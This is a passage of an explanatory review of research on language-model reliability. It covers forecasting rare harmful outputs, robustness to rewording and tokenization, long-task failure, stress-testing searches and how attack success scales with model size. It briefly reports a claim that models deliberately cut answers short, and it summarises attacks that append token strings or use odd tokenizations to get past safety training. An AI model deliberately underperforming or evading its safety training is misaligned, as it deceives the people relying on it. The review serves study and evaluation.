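1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that at the top end the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. Fit that line.
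3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

As a result, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10^−6 probability of failure and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. At that rate, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures.

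Jones and colleagues' main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries designed to elicit instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which assumed normally distributed scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because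 they make a model look safer than it is.

These results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that is closer to what a developer wants to know. They sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. They also predicted correctly, 75% of the time, whether any query would work on more than half of its runs.

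A deployment can be risky even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The method assumes that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption fails when attackers adapt their requests to the model or ordinary users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test data. A popular model receives billions of queries, so a forecast from 1,000 test queries would have to extend at least six orders of magnitude.

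### Changed names, numbers and irrelevant details

The earlier results for Qwen-3 8B showed that rewording a question can affect correctness more than repeating it does. Mathematics problems allow a more controlled rewording test, because a computer can change the details and calculate the correct answer to the new problem.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned English grade-school math problems into templates with replaceable parts. Models' accuracy varied considerably between versions of the same question. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nine languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Twi. Its authors made five new versions of each of 248 questions by changing the names, the numbers or both, with or without an irrelevant sentence. In a question about how much Janet earns from her ducks' eggs, the irrelevant sentence is that her uncle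 brings her 41 apples every week.

Changing the names in the questions made almost no difference to scores, but changing the numbers lowered them. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.4% on the original questions, 84.7% with new names, 72.7% with new numbers, and 71.1% with both new numbers and an irrelevant sentence. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell much less, from 90.2% to 85.4% in the hardest of these conditions.

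Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness does not depend on size, because larger Gemma 3 models lost more accuracy than smaller ones while the larger GPT-OSS model lost less. The table shows their results, averaged over the nine languages, on tasks with names and numbers changed and an irrelevant sentence added.

| Model | Original | Altered | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Growth in error rate |
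|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.9% | 32.1% | 16.8 | 34% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.3% | 49.4% | 16.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6% | 54.6% | 17.0 | 24% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67.0% | 52.3% | 14.7 | 22% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1% | 70.4% | 8.7 | 11% | 42% |

The larger GPT-OSS model does better on every measure. For Gemma, the effect of size depends on the measure. All three Gemma models lost about the same number of accuracy points, but the larger ones lost a smaller share of their accuracy and had a larger proportional increase in error rate.

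Averaging over languages also makes the smallest Gemma model look more robust than it is. It answered only 4.4% of the original questions in Twi correctly, so its accuracy there could fall by at most 4.4 points. In English, where all three models started above 85%, accuracy fell by 24 points for the 4B model, 16 for the 12B model and 18 for the 27B model. The Gemma results are therefore weak evidence that larger models are more fragile.

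Newer models lost less than older ones. In the same condition as the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 15.3 points and Gemini 3 Flash lost 6.9. Some of the improvement may come from extended reasoning, which Xu and colleagues switched off for Gemini 2.5 Flash but could not switch off for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Unusual tokens and blocked words

An input can also change in a way no reader would notice. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. The word "time" might be a single token, but the tokens "t" and "ime" spell the same word. Training uses the standard split almost exclusively.

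In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) replaced the standard split of text into tokens with random valid splits, in 27 languages and six kinds of task. On average, Llama-3.1-8B lost 24% of its accuracy, Qwen3-8B lost 11% and Gemma-3-12B lost 10%. Unusual splits usually make the input longer, but most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits of nearly the same length as the standard one.

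On MLQA, a multilingual question-answering test, unusual tokens reduced Qwen3's accuracy by 14.65% for the 4B model, 12.00% for the 8B model and 10.84% for the 14B model, relative to accuracy with standard tokens. The absolute loss stayed at about seven percentage points. The relative loss fell because accuracy with standard tokens rose from 47.6% for the smallest model to 65.3% for the largest.

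The mathematics results are better evidence that size helps. All three models scored about 45% with standard tokens, and the relative loss fell as size increased, from 21.1% to 19.9% and then 16.2%, or from about 9.3 to 7.3 percentage points overall. On the multiple-choice tests, the 14B model also lost slightly less than the 8B model, but the 4B model often failed to follow the instructions, which made its results meaningless. The improvement is modest, and all three models are small and from the same family.

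In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) disturbed models' output without changing the input. Whenever a model was about to start a new word, their software blocked the most likely token, or the top few, and made the model continue with the next most likely one. They measured retention, the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct. The models came from four open families and ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

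Retention generally rose with model size and also depended on instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. When only the first choice was blocked, Qwen2.5-7B kept 8% of its correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems before this training and 48% after it.

In a control experiment, Kamijo and colleagues blocked tokens in the middle of words, and accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% because the text became garbled. When they blocked tokens at the start of words, Gemma 3 12B still scored 81%, so the main test measures more than coping with broken spelling.

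The evidence on size is less precise. Each comparison used only 100 questions, so the margin of error is around ten points. The largest models also ran only in compressed form, and compression can itself reduce robustness. In one condition, it lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 62% to 44%.

By contrast, *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) reports no relationship between size and robustness. Baxi asks each model for more and more detail about a concept, then cites an invented expert to see whether the model objects. The design is too weak to support a conclusion about size. With nine models, the result is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a strong positive one. Baxi also assigns parameter counts to closed models such as GPT-5, whose developers have not published them. One component of factual accuracy appears in the denominator of the robustness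 index, so a more accurate model can get a lower score, and models that were better at rejecting the invented expert did tend to score worse.

### What a loss of accuracy can mean

A model that does worse on an altered task may be fragile, but the alteration may also have made the task harder. Xu and colleagues classified Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors on English questions with new numbers and found arithmetic errors in 14.8% of answers, logical errors in 4.8% and misreadings in 0.8%. If the new numbers made the arithmetic harder, part of the drop in accuracy reflects that difficulty and not a failure to recognise the same problem.

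The blocked-word test made some tasks impossible. Nearly every model scored zero on programming, because a Python function needs the word "return" and a synonym won't work. On multiple-choice questions, the software could block the letter of the right answer. Kamijo and colleagues included both as examples of cases where their method no longer measures reasoning. Paraphrasing carries a similar risk, since a small change of wording can make a clear question ambiguous.

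The original test may also have leaked into the training data. The English problems behind *MGSM-Pro* have been public since 2021, so a model may have memorised some of the answers. Its original score would then be too high, and the drop would partly measure memorisation. This could distort comparisons between models of different sizes, because larger models can memorise more and would seem to lose more when the numbers change. Comparing the new versions with each other can avoid this problem, since a model is unlikely to have seen any of them. Xu and colleagues found that five new versions per question were enough for a fairly stable ranking of models. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked third on the original questions but seventh on the new versions.

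How much a weakness matters depends on how often users run into it. An alteration that causes 20 extra failures per 100 altered requests, but affects only one request in 1,000, adds one failure per 5,000 requests overall. Unusual tokenization is probably rare in ordinary use. Ghosh and Jyothi point to developers who change a tokenizer after training and to attackers who use odd splits to get past safety training. Irrelevant details are common in real requests, so a model's score with them added may be closer to its everyday performance than its original score.

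## Making tasks longer or harder until models fail

Repeating a task shows how consistent a model is at one level of difficulty. To find the level at which it fails, researchers keep the type of task the same and increase one variable, such as the number of steps, the size of a puzzle or the amount of text in the context.

In most real tasks, length and difficulty rise together. A larger software project has more steps, but it also has harder ones and needs more planning. Many of these tests therefore use artificial tasks whose steps are all about equally easy, so that length is the most likely reason for a failure. Sinha and colleagues also removed the need for planning by supplying the plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

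### A running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

Sinha and colleagues gave this task to four Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion), which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. An average accuracy of 95.5% per turn is enough to produce that failure rate, so a one-turn test would have shown little sign of the problem.

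Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones in the same family. The prompt supplied all the knowledge needed, so the usual explanation for the benefits of size, that larger models know more, doesn't apply here. One possible explanation is that large models contain redundant internal circuits whose errors partly cancel out. The researchers tried to imitate this by sampling several answers per turn from Gemma 3 12B and taking the most common one, but this helped only slightly.

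### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This could happen because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

If the history contains no errors, turn 100 involves the same work as turn 1 after a longer conversation, so any loss of accuracy comes from length. Any further loss as the share of planted errors rises is self-conditioning. Both effects appeared, but using larger models fixed only the effect of length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors increased.

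This may be because pretraining rewards a model for continuing the pattern in its context, even when that pattern is a series of wrong totals. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help.

Reasoning before each answer did help Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 then stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of likely continuations, may have weakened their tendency to copy the context. Their reasoning also never referred to their earlier answers, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it covers only one family of models.

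Telling models to check their previous total first was less successful. It helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the extra text filled their context and they then failed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check.

Reasoning also lets a model do far more in one turn. The researchers searched for the most words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six.

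| Model, with reasoning | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would require an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. But a list of numbers can be added in any order, so a model could in principle take shortcuts. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to do in parallel, and found the same pattern. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices.

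### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Three months before that study, a group at Apple had read similar failures very differently. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles of adjustable size:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
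- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers in a row that has one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks. Reasoning models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, but reasoned less near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded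 that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing on those cases. The objection was correct, and they have since dropped those cases. They point out that most of the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

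Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions don't fit into a model's output. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a solution for 12 disks but not for 13. This objection is weaker, because the models were failing at seven or eight disks. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut long answers short on purpose, citing output in which one model wrote that it was doing so. That may explain some failures, but in the Apple data the first illegal move on the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before length became an issue.

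Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat, a task of up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles, or even within one.

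### Why the collapse looks so sudden

Tower of Hanoi exaggerates how abruptly models fail. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which under the compounding law roughly squares the success rate. The table shows what a constant accuracy per move would produce.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
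| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that gets 99% of moves right goes from usually solving the puzzle to almost never solving it within four added disks, at the same accuracy per move. Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would give 18% at eight disks and 3% at nine, which is enough to explain the collapse.

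Constant accuracy is only an approximation. Raju and Netrapalli, who included Tower of Hanoi among their eight tasks, found that a law of independent errors fits the data poorly, because accuracy stays close to 100% for longer than the law predicts and then drops. They offer their theory of accumulating errors as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. Neither account explains why models that managed 31 moves of Tower of Hanoi failed at 11 moves of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer in training data.

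The sudden drop also doesn't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns. A newer paper, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), proposes that genuine reasoning should decline gradually as puzzles grow, while pattern matching should collapse abruptly. But the paper's own formula for Tower of Hanoi is the compounding law, which produces an abrupt drop for any model that makes occasional slips.

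Their results are still a useful update because they cover Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. On Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth difficulty level. GPT-5 Pro failed there but solved harder versions of Checker Jumping than the other models did. Only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable on River Crossing. On the remaining Apple puzzle, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed, often by identifying which blocks they have to clear first. The difficulty at which models fail has changed, but not uniformly across puzzles. All of these models are well behind the frontier of late 2026.

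### Failures of execution

Sinha and colleagues attribute the failures in the Apple results to execution. The models make dozens of correct moves before a mistake, which suggests that they had a correct plan. The Apple team also found that giving models the algorithm didn't help, which supports the view that finding it wasn't the problem. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though the test had few trials.

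The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out programs because they wanted to test whether models can follow logical steps themselves, and doubt that a model without this ability can coordinate tools on harder problems. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, takes the results as a sign that such models are very unlikely to lead to human-level AI. The essay acknowledges that many people also go wrong with eight disks, but argues that this is why people invented computers. A model that can write the program can use a computer too. The failures matter more for work that nobody can turn into a program, such as keeping track of the commitments in a long negotiation.

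If the trouble lies in execution, better procedures should help even when the model stays the same. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Their system works as follows:

1. Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
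2. The system discards any answer that is badly formatted or unusually long, since both are signs that the model has become confused.
3. It keeps sampling answers until one has three more votes than any other.

If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, the correct move wins the vote with probability p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³). This formula assumes that errors on repeated samples are independent. At 99% accuracy, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million, and at 99.9% about once in a billion. The full run had no errors, but people supplied both the strategy and the division into steps.

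In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and ran each step in a separate call. Most steps had almost no errors, but GPT-5.2 and o4-mini (both at low reasoning effort) got a few particular steps wrong more than half the time. More votes can't fix such a step, because the wrong answer keeps winning. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15 and 96% with 16, so tests that stopped at 14 would have missed the failure at 15.

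The hard steps differed from model to model, so the puzzle's difficulty alone doesn't explain them. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of them by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, so that it could detect when a move led to a dead end. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved all the puzzles with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour, and 80% of those with 17. Splitting a task into isolated steps prevents earlier mistakes from misleading the model, but it also removes context the model would need to detect new mistakes.

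### Mittal's test of nine models

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) asks whether a single law describes how agents fail as tasks get longer. The study covers 10,664 runs of nine older or smaller models, from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3, on four tasks. Three are keeping account balances, tracking a variable through a series of changes, and editing a short string. In the fourth, the agent follows a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each link, so it can't plan the route in advance.

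Mittal fitted three curves to each of the 36 combinations of model and task. A geometric decline, the pattern that the compounding law predicts, fitted best in 28. In most of the others, success was near-perfect up to some length and then fell sharply.

The three largest models had such sudden drops in success on the tool-calling task. If success declines geometrically, the success rate at 16 steps should equal the square of the rate at eight.

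| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

All three models did worse than the law predicts. The percentages match multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per cell, but the gaps for Llama and Qwen are too large to be due to chance. On this task, extrapolating from short versions would have greatly overstated the models' reliability.

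Per-step accuracy rose only weakly with size, with a correlation of 0.36 between accuracy and the logarithm of the parameter count. This evidence is thin because it comes from six open models from different developers, and the result would be compatible with no relationship even if each of the 24 combinations of model and task counted as a separate data point. Size mattered a good deal in the tool-calling task, where the three largest models succeeded 67% to 87% of the time at eight steps and none of the smaller open models exceeded 13%. The comparisons within model families by Sinha and colleagues are better evidence on size, and they show a clear benefit from larger models.

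The weakest part of the study is its forecast for real deployments. Mittal reports a mean per-step accuracy of 0.61 and projects success rates of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100 steps. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, and 0.61 to the 100th power is practically zero. Success rates of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100 steps would require per-step accuracies of about 0.90 and 0.986, so no single accuracy fits both.

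The figures could make sense if Mittal calculated a success rate for each combination of model and task and then averaged them. A few combinations with almost perfect accuracy would keep the average above zero at 100 steps while the rest fell to zero. In that case 24% would reflect the mix of models and tasks in the study, and few individual agents would have a success rate near it.

Mittal also found that average per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. Early mistakes that carry forward may explain this drop more simply than self-conditioning does. One wrong account balance can make every later balance wrong, even if the model does all the later arithmetic correctly. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by checking only whether each new total followed correctly from the previous one.

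### Number of steps or length of context

Longer tasks usually produce longer contexts, so either could cause the decline. Mittal argues that the number of steps is the cause. In one version of the tests, the agent saw only recent history and a summary of the current state. If long contexts were the problem, this should have helped, but success fell faster than with the full history. In another version, the agent received all the operations in a single message. It did worse overall, but success declined with length at about the same rate as before.

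These comparisons don't settle the matter. Shortening the history removes information as well as text, and Mittal thinks the agents suffered from losing their own earlier reasoning. The single-message version still gets longer as the number of operations grows. Neither version adds text while keeping the number of steps fixed. The runs also had at most 32 steps, so their contexts were short by current standards; Gemini 3 Pro accepts more than a million tokens.

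Sinha and colleagues' error-free histories are closer to a direct test, since the work in each turn stays the same while the conversation grows. Longer conversations reduced the accuracy of smaller models but had almost no effect on the largest ones within 100 turns. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, performance improved, the opposite of Mittal's result. The results probably differ because of what was removed. A running sum needs only the latest total, so dropping old turns removes earlier mistakes but no information the model needs.

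Pushkin and Abbé also found that a short context isn't enough for reliability. They limited the context in two ways, by running each step in isolation and by letting the model do as many steps as it could before restarting from the current position. Isolated steps were generally more reliable, except with GPT-5.2 on the larger puzzles.

Tests with much longer inputs do show a decline in performance. Mittal cites two, RULER (2024) and NoLiMa (2025), in which models generally used text well only up to lengths far below their advertised limits. Both tests are too old to show how large the decline is in current models.

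Newer evidence suggests that agents can fail because they lose information they still need. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) simulates scientific research in campaigns of several stages, in which older readings drop out of the agent's context unless it writes them in a notebook. In the main tests, a strong model solved most short campaigns but only 8 of the 14 campaigns with eight stages, while a scripted program solved 13 of those 14. In a later test with even longer campaigns, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 32 times. It had left part of the notebook empty in 29 of those failures, and in the other three it filled the notebook only after the readings it needed had dropped out of its context.

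The number of steps therefore better explains failures on short, simple tasks, at least for large models. For agents that work for hours, the evidence doesn't support Mittal's claim that context is unimportant. What stays in the context seems to matter at least as much as how long it is.

### From artificial tasks to real work

Sinha and colleagues regard success on their running-sum task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks. Real tasks have many possible actions and often more than one correct plan. Artificial tests that count any error as failure can underestimate how long a model can work usefully, because models can often repair their errors in real tasks. The tests can also overestimate it, because real steps are often harder than adding a two-digit number.

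Self-conditioning also seems to occur outside controlled experiments. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and found that the agent kept repeating or building on its earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). These figures are based on judgements from written descriptions, without the controls of the planted-error experiment.

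Strong models still fail many of the more realistic long tasks, often after a good start. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 of 77. For several weaker models, the average score with partial credit was 0.2 to 0.5 higher than the share of tasks solved. That partial progress is useful only if someone can pick up where the model left off.

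The software around a model can also affect how long a task can get before the model fails. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to trigger the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. When the model ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, its performance stayed comparatively stable.

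## Searching for inputs that make models fail

The tests described so far used inputs that researchers chose in advance or generated at random. Neither approach is good at finding rare failures, especially those that require several things to go wrong in a row. Suppose a system fails only if one particular event out of ten equally likely events happens at each of five steps. Random testing would trigger that failure once in 100,000 tries on average.

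A search can find a failure much faster if it can measure how close each input came to causing one. The search program proposes an input, scores it, keeps the inputs that came closest, changes them a little and repeats. If the score in the example rises with each correct event, the program can work out the steps one at a time and needs at most 50 tries, whereas without a score it can only guess.

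*STELLAR*, a testing tool for applications built on language models, runs a loop of this kind, varying the style and content of requests and adding disturbances. The same approach can also expose worse failures from a known weakness. Earlier tests replaced the familiar names in planning problems with abstract or obscure ones, a change that doesn't affect a conventional solver's answer. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) instead searches for the wording that harms performance most, and finds versions that make even strong planners fail.

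### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied a search to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. Other researchers have used the method on self-driving cars. It needs no knowledge of how the system works inside, only a simulator to run it in. At each moment of a simulated flight or drive, the search program chooses the disturbances, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles. It scores each run as follows:

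- A run that ends in a failure earns a fixed bonus.
- A run that ends safely loses points according to its miss distance, a measure of how close it came to failing.
- Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability. This is a negative number for an unlikely event, so improbable disturbances cost points.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program searches for the most likely route to a failure. It ranks a route through three 1-in-10 events (1 in 1,000 overall) above a route through a single 1-in-100,000 event. Likelihood matters because almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane too late for any software to prevent a crash.

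The program explores these routes with Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch is a different sequence of disturbances. At each fork it follows the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the branch's average score so far, N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of visits to that branch and c is a constant. The second term is larger for branches the program has rarely tried, which stops it from settling on the first failure it finds.

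Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. This would be useful for finding tasks that a model update has broken.

### Language models as drivers

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois adapted the method to language models in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*. The model drives a simulated car on a highway. It reads a text description of the position, speed, acceleration and lane of its own car and nearby cars, then chooses whether to accelerate, slow down, change lanes or do nothing.

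The researchers froze the simulation at a single moment and let the search program change what the model read. The program could switch the requested driving style between cautious and aggressive, hide up to three of the four types of sensor readings, remove the worked examples from the prompt, add noise to the numbers, and shuffle the order of the details. That gives 2 driving styles × 15 combinations of visible readings × 2 × 2 × 2 for the other three changes, or 240 settings.

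The model answered five times in each setting, and the researchers tried three definitions of a bad result. Two measure how much the five answers disagree. On one of these, five identical answers score 0, a three-to-two split scores 0.73 and five different answers score 1. The third uses the simulator's own reward, which is higher for driving fast and much lower for crashing.

The table shows how often the five answers included at least three different actions, averaged over 20 traffic situations, when one of the disagreement scores guided the search.

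| Model | Parameters | Search of the full space | Searches of about 60 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 61% | 61% to 64% |
| Dolphin 3.0 | 8 billion | 53% | 51% to 54% |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 24% | 18% to 27% |

Dolphin and Qwen are the same size, but Dolphin was erratic about twice as often, so size can't explain that difference. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the partial searches were efficient because they matched the full ones, but 60 settings picked at random would also contain about the same share of erratic ones as the full space. A search that targeted erratic settings should have found a higher share. Erratic settings were also so common that random testing would find one almost immediately, and a search is more useful when failures are rare.

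The tree is more informative about how disturbances combine. In one situation, Llama's answers were scattered when it had a cautious style and no examples (0.87 on the scale above). When the details were shuffled as well, Llama chose to slow down all five times. Hiding the lane readings too scattered the answers again, to 0.94. Testing each disturbance separately would have missed these reversals.

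Disagreement doesn't measure danger, though. A model's answers may reasonably vary when its input doesn't include which lane the other cars are in. In the same situation, with an aggressive style and only noisy speed readings, Llama accelerated all five times. The disagreement score for that setting is zero whether or not accelerating was safe. Searching with the simulator's reward can find consistent mistakes like this one, but it requires a simulator that can grade each decision. When the researchers used the results of such a search to choose prompts for Qwen on new drives, some of the prompts led to crashes, though not consistently, probably because the new situations differed from the 20 in the study.

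### Attack success and model size

In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately designs an input to make a model fail. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models resist such attacks better. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia is weak by modern standards, but its developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, so the Pythia models differ in little besides size.

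In six of the tasks, the model chooses between two labels: whether an email is spam, whether an IMDB film review is positive, which of two conversations is more helpful, which of two is more harmless, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. In a seventh task, used only with Qwen2.5, the model should refuse harmful requests. Each attack adds a short string of tokens to the input. A simple attack picks the tokens at random, and two stronger ones search for tokens that push the model towards the wrong answer.

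The attack success rate is the share of a model's correctly handled inputs that an attack turns into failures. Excluding inputs the model already gets wrong separates a lack of robustness from a lack of ability. The two are mixed in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), where attacks on an agent running the tiny Qwen3-0.6B succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but the agent was also useful on only 10.2% of ordinary tasks. This smallest agent was hard to misuse mainly because it could do so little, and both figures rose sharply in mid-sized models.

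Without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better on some of the tasks that Howe and colleagues used, but not on others. On the film reviews, one of the stronger attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on the film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam. They also held to their refusals steadily better as size increased, but those models had already gone through safety training.

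Chance explains part of this unevenness. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier report on the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) repeated the final training with different random seeds and from slightly different points near the end of pretraining. These changes could affect robustness more than a twofold difference in model size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold one. Comparing one small model with one large one is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

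The effect of the attacker's budget was much more regular. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the compute spent on the attack, the odds roughly follow ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b × κ^a, where a and b depend on the model and task. When a is 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 50% to 67%. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the compute budget. The researchers gave the attack ten rounds of search on film reviews and spam but only two on word length, so the success rates on the first two tasks are not comparable with the rate on word length.

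### When attackers and defenders both spend more

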